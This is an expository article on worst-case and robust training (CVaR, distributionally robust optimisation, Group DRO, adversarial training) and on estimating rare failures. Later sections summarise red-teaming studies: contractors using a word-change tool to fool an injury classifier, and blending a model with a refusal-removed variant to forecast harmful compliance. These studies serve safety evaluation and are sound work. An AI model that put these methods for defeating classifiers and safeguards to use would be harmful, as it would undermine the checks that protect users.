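$$\text{premium}=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{all losses pooled})-\text{average CVaR of the selected policies}$$

The premium is always zero for ordinary expected loss, because averaging within each sample and then across samples gives the overall mean. For CVaR, the premium can be positive even if training never selects a bad policy. In Besbes and Rieger's example, one action always has a loss of 1, while the other has a loss of 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Both actions have a CVaR of 1 at α = 50%. If the first training observation determines which action the policy takes, the pooled losses are 2 with probability 3/16, 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise.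 The worst half of these has a mean of 1.25, so the premium is 0.25.

This example also shows that CVaR conflicts with expected utility theory. Under the independence axiom, a random choice between two equally good gambles is as good as either, but here CVaR ranks the random choice as worse. Someone who accepts the axiom would say the premium reflects a flaw in CVaR, not a real harm. Minimising the tilted loss doesn't conflict with the axiom, because the tilted loss ranks policies in the same order as the expected value of $e^{\gamma L}$.

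For those who accept CVaR, the premium can be large. Besbes and Rieger calculated it for policies that minimise CVaR on a sample. In predictions judged by squared error, with α = 5% and samples of 100 to 1,600 cases, the premium made up 74% to 94% of the total shortfall from the best achievable CVaR. In a stock-ordering problem with α = 10%, its share rose from 76% with 110 observations to 97% with 6,430, because the premium fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ while the rest of the shortfall fell in proportion to $1/n$. The total shortfall fell from about 0.0098 with 110 observations to 0.0027 with 1,630. For comparison, the best order would earn an average profit of 0.0125 in its worst tenth of cases.

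The premium is a much smaller share of the shortfall in the alarm example. With logs of 10,000 checks, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and α = 1%, 63% of logs contain a failure, and training on them selects constant alarms. Training on the other 37% selects silence, which has a CVaR of 10. The selected policies have an average CVaR of 4.31, and their pooled losses have a CVaR of 4.67. The best possible CVaR is 1, so the premium of about 0.36 is only a tenth of the shortfall. Most of the shortfall comes from the logs without failures. Besbes and Rieger's high percentages come from problems where nearly every sample leads to a good action, so little of the shortfall comes from anything other than the premium.

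The importance of the premium also depends on how many models someone runs. The operator of a single trained system is exposed only to the policy that training selected. A company that retrains thousands of models bears their pooled losses, and testing each model separately will understate the company's tail risk. Such a company may be better off with a training method whose results vary less between samples, even if it is slightly biased. In Besbes and Rieger's squared-error problems, reducing that variation is worth more than an equal reduction in squared bias, and for some heavy-tailed distributions it becomes worth thousands of times more as the number of cases grows. Getting close to the limiting ratio can take a lot of data, however. In one of their examples, the premium was about 14 times the other part of the shortfall with 1,600 cases, while the limit was 418.

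## Does a worst-case objective change what a neural network learns?

A worst-case objective changes what a neural network learns under some conditions. If all errors are equally bad, the worst-case error rate over reweighted cases ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate. A network large enough to fit every training case may also end up nearly the same under either objective. Worst-case training has made a large difference where designers sorted the data into groups and kept the network from memorising the rare ones. Performance usually improved on the rare groups but got somewhat worse on the common ones.

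### When all errors are equally bad

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers trained by distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the worst-case loss over all reweightings of the training cases within a fixed divergence of equal weights. They proved that under 0–1 loss, of two classifiers, the one with the lower error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, provided that its worst-case error rate is below 1.

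The proof starts from the fact that all misclassified cases have the same loss. The opponent gains nothing by giving some of them more weight than others. Replacing their weights with the average weight leaves the expected loss unchanged, and it can't increase the divergence, because the function $f$ that defines the divergence is convex. The same holds for the correctly classified cases. The opponent therefore needs only two weights, $r_1$ for errors and $r_0$ for correct answers. If the classifier's error rate is $e$, they must satisfy

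$$e\,r_1+(1-e)\,r_0=1,\qquad e\,f(r_1)+(1-e)\,f(r_0)\le\delta$$

The worst-case error rate is $e\,r_1$, which depends on the classifier only through $e$ and rises with $e$. If a second classifier makes more errors than the first, the opponent needs less reweighting to raise its error rate to the first classifier's worst case, and can use the rest of the allowance to raise it further.

With the chi-square divergence, for example, the worst-case error rate is

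$$e+\sqrt{\delta\,e(1-e)}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.5, an error rate of 5% becomes 20% in the worst case, and 10% becomes 31%. At an error rate of two thirds, the opponent can put all the weight on errors, so the worst case reaches 100%. The theorem needs its condition because every classifier with a higher error rate has this same worst case, so the objective does not distinguish between them.

The theorem doesn't cover the alarm example, because a missed failure there causes 1,000 times the loss of a false alarm. Two policies can then have the same mean loss but very different worst cases, so minimising CVaR could change the operator's policy. The equivalence is therefore mainly a warning for designers who score a classifier by its error rate and expect DRO to make it safer.

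In practice, designers train on cross-entropy because the 0–1 loss has no useful gradient. With cross-entropy, DRO changes the training objective, but this does not necessarily help. For models with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues show that any point where DRO training can settle is also one where ERM can settle if it uses a steeper loss, one that exaggerates large losses. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without generally reducing its errors on a changed distribution. In tests of linear classifiers on eight data sets, DRO achieved the lowest worst-case cross-entropy but had a higher error rate than ERM on all eight.

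The equivalence no longer holds if the opponent has less freedom. Suppose two classifiers each get 5% of cases wrong. One has the same error rate in every group, while the other gets every case wrong in a group that makes up 5% of the data. An opponent who can reweight individual cases can raise both error rates equally. If the opponent can change only the shares of the groups, the first classifier's error rate stays at 5%, while the second's can rise to 100%.

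Hu and colleagues therefore proposed giving all the cases in a group the same weight. With the classes as groups, this lowered the worst-case error rate on seven of the eight data sets. On a data set of letters, the worst-case rate fell from 36.6% under ERM to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rate rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. The designer has to choose the groups, and Hu and colleagues suggest basing them on what might change, such as the time and place of collection.

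### When the network fits every training case

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a different reason why worst-case training may have no effect. Large networks can often fit every training case almost exactly. Every training loss is then close to zero, and so are the mean, the mean of the worst 1% and the largest loss. Many networks achieve this, and the starting point and training procedure, not the objective, determine which one training finds.

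The argument is simplest for a linear model with more adjustable numbers than training cases. Under squared error, each step of gradient descent changes the model's settings $w$ by

$$-\eta\sum_i q_i\,\big(w\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where $q_i$ is the weight of case $i$ and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Whatever the weights are, the change is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. If no input is a combination of the others, only one such sum, added to the starting point, fits every case. Any training that brings all the losses to zero must end there.

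Suppose a healthy machine has inputs (1, 0, 1) and a target output of 0, and a failing machine has inputs (0, 1, 1) and a target of 3. Training that starts from zero ends at the settings (−1, 2, 1), whether the failing machine has the same weight as the healthy one or 1,000 times as much. The settings (0, 3, 0) fit both machines equally well but give a different output for a new machine with inputs (0, 0, 1), and no choice of weights makes training reach them. The weights affect only how quickly the model learns each case.

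Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The linear model they trained on these images reached the same parameters under three methods: ERM, fixed weights that made the two digits count equally, and Group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the higher loss.

For squared error, they prove that a very wide network behaves almost the same way, because its settings move so little during training that it stays close to a linear model. As the width grows, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network shrinks to zero, even on new inputs. The proof needs several assumptions:

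- The network is fully connected and extremely wide.
- Training continues indefinitely, in small steps.
- The weight of each case settles at a fixed value above zero. CVaR training may violate this, since it gives no weight to cases below its threshold.

Networks of ordinary width can change much more during training than wide ones, so the theorem may not hold for them. It also doesn't cover models that never fit their training data, or wide classifiers trained with cross-entropy and no penalty on their parameters. As such a classifier's loss approaches zero, its parameters grow without limit and it stops resembling a linear model.

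A penalty on large changes to the settings can make the weights matter, but only if it is strong enough to stop the network from fitting the data. In the six-image experiment, the three methods still ended at the same settings with a weak penalty. With a penalty 100 times as strong, they ended at different settings, but none fitted the training images exactly. Stopping training early can also help, because the weights influence the path that training takes. However, Zhai and colleagues note that large comparisons on realistic data in 2021 found little improvement over ERM even with early stopping.

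A network can fit the rare cases in its training data without learning to handle new ones. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network by ERM to tell bright squares from dark ones. In 98% of the training images, the brightness of the background also indicated the right answer. The network classified all 800 training images correctly, including the eight in each of the two groups where the background was misleading. On new images, its accuracy in the worst group was 1.8%. It had apparently memorised the 16 exceptions, which left a worst-case objective with almost no training error to reduce.

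### How Group DRO works

Group DRO uses labelled groups in the training data and minimises the highest average loss in any group. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced the standard algorithm, which gives each group $g$ a weight $\beta_g$. In each step, it measures the group's average loss $L_g$, updates the weights and then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses:

$$\beta_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\beta_g\,e^{\nu L_g}}{\sum_h\beta_h\,e^{\nu L_h}}$$

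The number $\nu$ controls how fast the group weights change. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and $\nu$ is 0.1. After 20 steps, the group with the higher loss has 88% of the weight. In practice, its loss should fall as its weight grows, and the weights then stop shifting.

The choice of groups determines what the worst case means. In the alarm example without a sensor, let the groups be healthy machines and failing ones. An operator who raises the alarm with probability $q$ has an average loss of $q$ on healthy machines and $1{,}000(1-q)$ on failing ones. Group DRO makes these losses equal at $q=1{,}000/1{,}001$, which is the minimax rule from earlier. With outcomes as groups, the worst case therefore covers every possible failure rate, and the rule doesn't depend on how rare failures actually are. If the groups were types of machine instead,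 a rare failure would still be weighted by its frequency within its type.

The best-known tests of Group DRO use two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear in front of water. A network can do well on average by relying on the background, but it then fails on waterbirds in front of land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. Waterbirds in front of land and blond men each make up about 1% of their dataset. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports the following accuracies, with the average weighted by each group's share of the training data.

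| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3% | 62.6% | 94.9% | 47.7% |
| Group DRO | 92.7% | 90.6% | 92.6% | 89.3% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 97.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 80.7% |

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common each group is in deployment. Suppose the same group is the worst under both objectives and makes up 1% of cases. In 10,000 Waterbirds cases, Group DRO makes 28 fewer errors than ERM in that group but about 490 more in the other groups. It therefore lowers the expected loss only if an error in the worst group is more than about 17 times as bad as an error in any other group. If all errors are equally bad, the worst group would have to make up more than about 15% of cases. Group DRO is easier to justify on CelebA, where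 the corresponding thresholds are about 6.5 times and 6%.

The last row of the table shows that worst-group accuracy can improve without much loss of average accuracy. The method in that row, deep feature reweighting, first trains a network by ERM and then retrains only its final layer on equal numbers of examples from each group. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy nearly matched Group DRO's, and its average accuracy was almost as high as ERM's. The ERM network must already have detected the bird's shape as well as the background, but relied on the background. On CelebA, the method did worse than Group DRO on both measures.

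These gains depend on preventing the memorisation that Zhai and colleagues describe. According to Delzer and Bender, Sagawa and colleagues used early stopping and a strong penalty on large network weights, because a network can otherwise reach a low loss in every training group while still relying on the background. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of cases in the group and $C$ is a constant, to give small groups more influence. Without these measures, Zhai and colleagues note, the network's accuracy on new cases from the worst group eventually drops to about that of ERM.

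### Worst-case training without groups

In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared DRO with and without groups on the same task, predicting from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They divided people into six groups by race and income. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, while the test data followed the real distribution. For DRO without groups, they used Wasserstein DRO, in which the opponent alters the training cases and is penalized for the size of each change. They also tried a combination, in which the opponent can alter cases within each group and change the groups' weights.

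| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with altered cases | 71.5% | 61.3% |

DRO without groups did worse than ERM on both measures. Konti and colleagues attribute this to the largest groups still dominating its objective. White people with lower incomes made up 64% of the data, and altering cases doesn't change that share.

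The improvement from Group DRO may look larger than it is because this average weights every group equally, although the three higher-income groups make up only about 24% of the data. A network that predicts a low income for nearly everyone scores badly on this measure, even though most of its predictions are right. Since income was also the label, Group DRO partly corrected for the rarity of high incomes. Lowering the decision threshold might have achieved some of the same improvement without retraining.

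### Changes within a group

Group DRO protects against changes in group proportions, but its uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the groups as they appear in training. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when a minority group itself changes. They trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was only 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the standard version of CelebA. Its average accuracy hardly changed, at 92.4%, so an operator who monitored only the average would have missed the problem.

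The paper's own method adds a second opponent that can shift each case's internal representation, the numbers that the network passes to its final layer. The permitted shift is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, so it is larger for small groups, whose few examples are less likely to be typical. In the test on blond men with glasses, where the groups changed, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 59.8% to 72.1%, which still left an error rate of about 28%, and lowered average accuracy from 92.4% to 91.3%. On the standard version of CelebA, where the groups stayed the same, worst-group accuracy was 90.4% and average accuracy was 92.7%, both slightly above Group DRO.

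A milder change had less effect. When the training waterbirds on land were all waterfowl and the test ones were all seabirds, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.7%, which is higher than on the original data. Jo and colleagues traced the higher score to three landbird species that the original data set mislabels as waterbirds. With corrected labels, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the original test, so the change of species reduced its accuracy by about 2.4 points. Part of the difficulty in a worst group can come from wrong labels, and a worst-case objective will then push the network towards fitting them.

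Konti and colleagues found a similar weakness when they varied the share of well-educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to between 40% and 45%, while their combined method's stayed above 60%.

### Very small groups

Many of the successful tests had hundreds of examples from each minority group. Delzer and Bender made the problem harder by using 800 training images for most tasks, with only eight in each minority group. In each task, a misleading feature usually indicated the right answer. They used Group DRO to correct networks already trained by ERM, whereas designers normally use it from the start. The averages here count every group equally.

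| Task | Misleading feature | ERM, average / worst | Group DRO, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% / 1.8% | 61.3% / 50.3% |
| Smiling | Strength of a watermark | 51.3% / 7.3% | 56.3% / 4.8% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% / 38.2% | 73.0% / 39.4% |
| Cancer in tissue | Tint from the hospital's equipment | 55.3% / 9.2% | 72.6% / 53.9% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 72.5% / 48.1% | 79.2% / 66.7% |

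Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy in eight of the nine versions of the tasks, often by a lot. But for blond hair the gain was only about one percentage point, compared with about 42 points in Jo and colleagues' results on the full data set. The small sample probably explains much of the difference, although Delzer and Bender also started from a network that had already fitted its training images.

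Generating new images worked better than reweighting old ones. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a program edits each image until the network changes its answer, and a judge decides whether the true answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. This method had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine versions, and raised accuracy on the worst group in the squares task to 88.3%. It had an advantage over Group DRO because its judge, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. Group DRO's only information about the minority groups came from their labels and the few training images.

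Group labels are often missing in practice, so Delzer and Bender also tried to infer them by clustering maps of the image regions the network relied on. They couldn't obtain usable labels for four of the nine versions. In one version of the cancer task, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with the true labels but 38.6% with the inferred ones, slightly below the uncorrected network's 42.1%.

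In the smiling task, inferred labels gave a much better result than true ones, 40.8% against 4.8%, although only a fifth of the images in one inferred minority group belonged there. This was probably luck, because Delzer and Bender chose among versions of the network by their accuracy on validation data with only two images per minority group. A single image could therefore change a group's accuracy by 50 points. An engineer with so few examples can't tell whether worst-group training has worked.

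### Estimated groups in pretrained models

Worst-group training with estimated groups has worked better in extensively pretrained models. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) studied TabPFN, a network that labels a new table row by comparing that row with labelled ones. They clustered the model's internal representations of the rows within each class, treated the clusters as groups and applied Group DRO.

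Their main method adjusted only 8,320 numbers, 0.016% of the model, which control how much weight the model gives each labelled row. They trained the same numbers with ERM and with DRO, so that only the objective differed. Across five data sets, on subjects such as income, credit default and online shopping, average worst-group accuracy was 47.3% with ERM and 72.6% with DRO. When they updated the whole model instead, the averages were 48.0% with ERM and 69.0% with DRO. This is strong evidence that the objective can matter even for a large network, at least over a limited period of training.

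In a simulation, the training data had two large groups, each with 45% of the rows, and two small groups, each with 5%. A typical row from a small group gave 23% of its attention to labelled rows from its own group before the adjustment and 56% after it. For a typical row from a large group, the share fell from 97% to 64%. The adjustment did not change the model's internal representations, so the improvement came entirely from using them differently, as with retraining the final layer on Waterbirds.

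Over the five data sets, the mean accuracy across groups also rose, from 73.8% for the original model to 79.3%. As in the income test by Konti and colleagues, this mean counts every group equally and each group combines an attribute with a label, so some of the improvement may come from giving the rarer label more weight. The higher mean doesn't show that the model makes fewer errors in total.

The results were worse for some other data. For incomes in Massachusetts, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%, and mean accuracy from 83.0% to 80.0%. The original model had no group with very low accuracy there, so there was less to gain. The estimated groups may also have differed from the ones Kim and colleagues used for testing. A designer can't assume minimising the worst loss over estimated groups will help the groups people care about.

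### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the opponent changes the inputs instead of the weights. The network minimises the average loss after the opponent has made the most harmful change to each input, up to a size of $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(y_i,f(x_i+d,w)\big)$$

For each training case, the algorithm moves the input a few small steps in the direction that raises the loss, bringing it back within the limit if it goes too far. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the changed input. The method that Jo and colleagues added to Group DRO does this to internal representations, taking one step per case. Konti and colleagues' DRO without groups is also a form of adversarial training, but it penalizes the size of the change instead of limiting it.

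This objective takes the worst case for each input but still averages over the inputs, so a failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000 training cases still has a weight of only 1 in 10,000. Like Wasserstein DRO in general, adversarial training is better suited to small disturbances, such as a few altered pixels or a slightly faulty sensor, than to rare kinds of cases. This may be why it did not help the small groups in the income test.

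Adversarial training can also reduce ordinary accuracy, as a simplified version of a well-known example shows. Suppose half the machines in a test set are about to fail. One sensor is right 95% of the time, and nobody can disturb it. Another 100 sensors each give a weak signal, averaging 0.3 for a failing machine and −0.3 for a healthy one, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging these 100 readings reduces the noise to a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. ERM therefore relies almost entirely on the weak sensors.

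Suppose an opponent can shift each weak sensor's reading by up to 0.6. Shifting them all in the wrong direction changes their average from 0.3 to −0.3 and lowers their combined accuracy to 0.13%. Adversarial training therefore produces a model that uses only the sturdy sensor, which is right 95% of the time with or without the opponent. In 10,000 undisturbed cases, this raises the number of errors from about 13 to 500. The extra errors are worth accepting if the opponent is real, but not if the disturbances are random and tend to cancel out.

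How much average accuracy falls depends on what the opponent is allowed to do. In Jo and colleagues' experiments, adding small shifts to Group DRO never lowered average accuracy by more than about one percentage point. The permitted shifts were small for the large groups, which determine most of the average.

### Robustness to most disturbances

Probabilistic robustness is a compromise between average-case and adversarial training. It requires the network to be right for all but a small fraction of random disturbances, such as 1%. One way to train for it is to minimise the CVaR of the loss over the disturbances to each input:

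$$\min_w\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big(L\big(y_i,f(x_i+d,w)\big)\Big),\qquad d\ \text{random}$$

As α approaches zero, the objective approaches that of adversarial training, as long as the random disturbances can take every value the opponent can choose. A small α requires many random disturbances per input.

In the sensor example, suppose each weak sensor's reading shifts by an independent random amount between −0.6 and 0.6. The shifts mostly cancel out, and the average of the weak sensors is still right 99.8% of the time. For 98.6% of machines, the average is right under at least 99% of the possible shifts. The sturdy sensor meets that standard for only 95% of machines, so the weak sensors are the better choice for probabilistic robustness.

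The designer must be confident that the disturbances are random and independent. If a temperature change shifts all 100 sensors in the same direction, the errors no longer cancel out. If an attacker chooses the shifts, the weak sensors are right only 0.13% of the time.

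## How can a model be tested and trained against failures missing from its data?

Objectives that only change the weights of training cases all have the same limit. If case $i$ has a loss of $L_i$ and a weight of $q_i$, and the weights add up to 1, then

$$\sum_i q_iL_i\;\le\;\max_i L_i$$

A weighted average of the recorded losses can't exceed the largest one. If a log of 1,000 checks contains no failures, a policy of never raising the alarm has zero loss on every check, so its mean, CVaR and worst-case loss are all zero. The operator needs information beyond the recorded losses, which can come from more tests, a simulator that produces dangerous cases on demand, near misses or the inner workings of the model.

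### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. If its failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

According to the rule of three, if n independent checks find no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when the failure rate is above 1 in 1,001, so an operator who wants 95% confidence before staying silent needs about 3,000 checks without a failure.

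Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a company that thinks one crash caused by its driverless car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million faultless miles. The car is then worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one crash per 100 million miles. They note that the company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles. Even a faultless test of that length would be weak evidence, because a car that averages one crash per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of completing it without causing a crash. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 million faultless miles to be 95% confident that the crash rate is low enough. A thousand cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take almost 14 months to cover that distance.

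American roads see about one death per 100 million miles driven, so showing that driverless cars kill no more often than human drivers takes about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 470 million miles. The test miles must also resemble the miles the cars will drive later, and after a major software update, the old record may poorly predict the new system's death rate.

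### Sampling dangerous cases on purpose

Importance sampling makes failures more common in a test and then corrects for having done so. Suppose one track in 1,000 in a driving simulator is icy, and a car crashes on 10% of icy tracks but never on dry ones. Its true crash rate is 1 in 10,000, and about 90% of ordinary tests with 1,000 runs would show no crash at all. Importance sampling takes four steps:

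1. Choose a new distribution of tracks, such as half icy and half dry.
2. Give each run a weight, equal to the true probability of its kind of track divided by the new one. An icy run gets 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a dry run gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998.
3. Run the tests and add up the weights of the runs that end in a crash.
4. Divide the total by the number of runs.

In 1,000 runs, about 500 tracks are icy and the car crashes on about 50 of them. Their weights add up to 0.1, so the estimated crash rate is 0.0001, which is correct. The typical error is about 14%, and ordinary sampling would need about 526,000 runs to match it. If $P$ is the true distribution, $Q$ the new one, and $c_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

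$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

The estimate is right on average for any $Q$ that includes every kind of case that can fail, but a badly chosen $Q$ can make individual estimates far too low or too high. Suppose the car also crashes on 1 in 10,000 dry tracks, which doubles its true crash rate. About 95% of tests with 500 dry runs have no dry-track crash, so the estimate usually stays near half the true rate. In the remaining tests, a single dry-track crash adds 0.002 to the estimate and makes it about ten times too high.

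Uesato and colleagues show that the best $Q$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from starting conditions $x$. When crashes happen on both kinds of track, only 3% of the tracks should be icy, and the test still needs about half as many runs as ordinary sampling. Importance sampling therefore saves little when many failures are spread thinly over ordinary cases.

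Nobody knows $f$ in advance, and the system being tested fails too rarely to provide enough data for learning it. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict failures using data from earlier in the system's training, when it failed more often. They tested simulated cars, which failed if they hit a wall, and simulated humanoids, which failed if they fell over. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran only the one the network rated most likely to cause a failure, and repeated this until a run failed.

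| Task | Runs to find one failure, random / guided | Runs to estimate the failure rate, random / guided |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 / 5 | 11,000 / 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 / 33 | 510,000 / 15,000 |

The first column of results gives the median over five trained systems. The predictor cut the number of runs needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 for driving and about 3,100 for the humanoid. The second column gives the number of runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence. The predictor reduced this number less, by factors of 14 and 34, because finding a failure takes only one weakness, while estimating the rate requires covering every kind of failure.

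Random testing also made it hard to choose between systems. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller, and 36 of them never failed in random tests. Guided testing led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Guided testing depends on earlier versions failing in similar ways to the final one. Repeating the situations that had caused failures during training sometimes revealed no failures, because the system had learned to handle those situations but not similar ones.

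### Rare outputs of language models

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, and a harmful reply may appear only once in thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues made unsafe versions of a model, sampled replies from them and reweighted the results to estimate how often the original model would give a harmful reply. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful reply about 95% of the time.

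Pernice and Aranguri used a less safe model in another way. They blended Qwen 3 4B's scores for each next word with those of a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They then measured how often the blends complied with a harmful request and extrapolated to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share of the blend increased. For example, if blends that are 40%, 60% and 80% original comply 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the forecast for the original model is 0.01%.

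Their method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling and beat importance sampling. But the test measured only how well each method separated prompts the model never complied with in 100,000 attempts from prompts it complied with at least once. That is easier than estimating the probability itself. Pernice and Aranguri tested one small model and warn that the straight line may not hold elsewhere.

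Both approaches need another model that misbehaves more often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how to train one without any examples of the rare event, by replacing the yes-or-no outcome with a smoother substitute. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) combines samples from several altered distributions of replies to measure probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling can.

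### Training on failures that people find

Once testers have found failures, developers can add them to the training data. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that injured a character. They called it a "catastrophic" failure when the classifier let such a continuation through.

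Ziegler and colleagues first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples. Contractors then wrote injurious passages that the classifier rated as safe, and another language model paraphrased them. Later, contractors used a tool that suggested word changes likely to fool the classifier. After each round, they retrained the classifier with the new examples.

Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier resisted many attacks that had fooled earlier versions. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so they mostly exposed old weaknesses that the training had not removed.

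Most of the classifiers' reliability on ordinary text seems to have come from a very low decision threshold. They rejected anything with a score above roughly 0.002. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this threshold would be appropriate when missing an injury is about 500 times as bad as a needless rejection. But the scores probably weren't accurate probabilities, because Ziegler and colleagues had increased the share of injurious examples in the training data. They chose the threshold by lowering it as far as they could without making the stories noticeably worse.

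At these thresholds, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages, and an intermediate version missed 3. With so few misses, the test couldn't have detected a moderate improvement in reliability. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 1 in 390, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

The classifiers also rejected about a quarter of the safe passages. This did little harm, because the story generator could try again, and human judges rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. A doctor's assistant that rejected a quarter of sound recommendations would be much less useful. Ziegler and colleagues say others need to test whether such strict thresholds work on more open-ended tasks.

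### Forecasting from near misses

A test without failures can still contain near misses. Jones and colleagues, who compared small evaluations with deployments of billions of queries, measure how close each query comes to causing a failure. Their elicitation probability $p$ is the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, and they convert it to a score:

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with $p$, and its scale makes the highest scores easier to extrapolate. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that the top of many distributions has one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel, the share $S(\psi)$ of queries with a score above $\psi$ approximately satisfies

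$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ queries, they find the score at which $S(\psi)=1/n$ and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. The exponent's magnitude falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and on the fitted line it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore $10^{-4.5}$, about 1 in 32,000, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, and about 1 in 2,400 for the riskiest of 100,000.

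Jones and colleagues asked four Claude models for instructions to make dangerous substances, and used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

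These forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even when they do, the forecasts can fail if the evaluation misses a rare but dangerous kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in 100 million. A test with a million prompts would probably include none of these, but users who sent ten billion prompts would send about 100 of them. The highest scores in the test would then come only from ordinary prompts.

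Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into parts:

- Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high.
- Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low.
- A dangerous kind of case that is missing from the test makes it too low.

They then tested 11 language models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters on real user prompts marked as toxic. The risk score measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. This result is more worrying than the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported, although it concerns a different behaviour and comes from a single collection of prompts.

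### Training a model to fail predictably

A better forecasting formula won't help if common inputs carry no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum, in a paper that also appeared as *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, therefore change the model so that the existing formula works.

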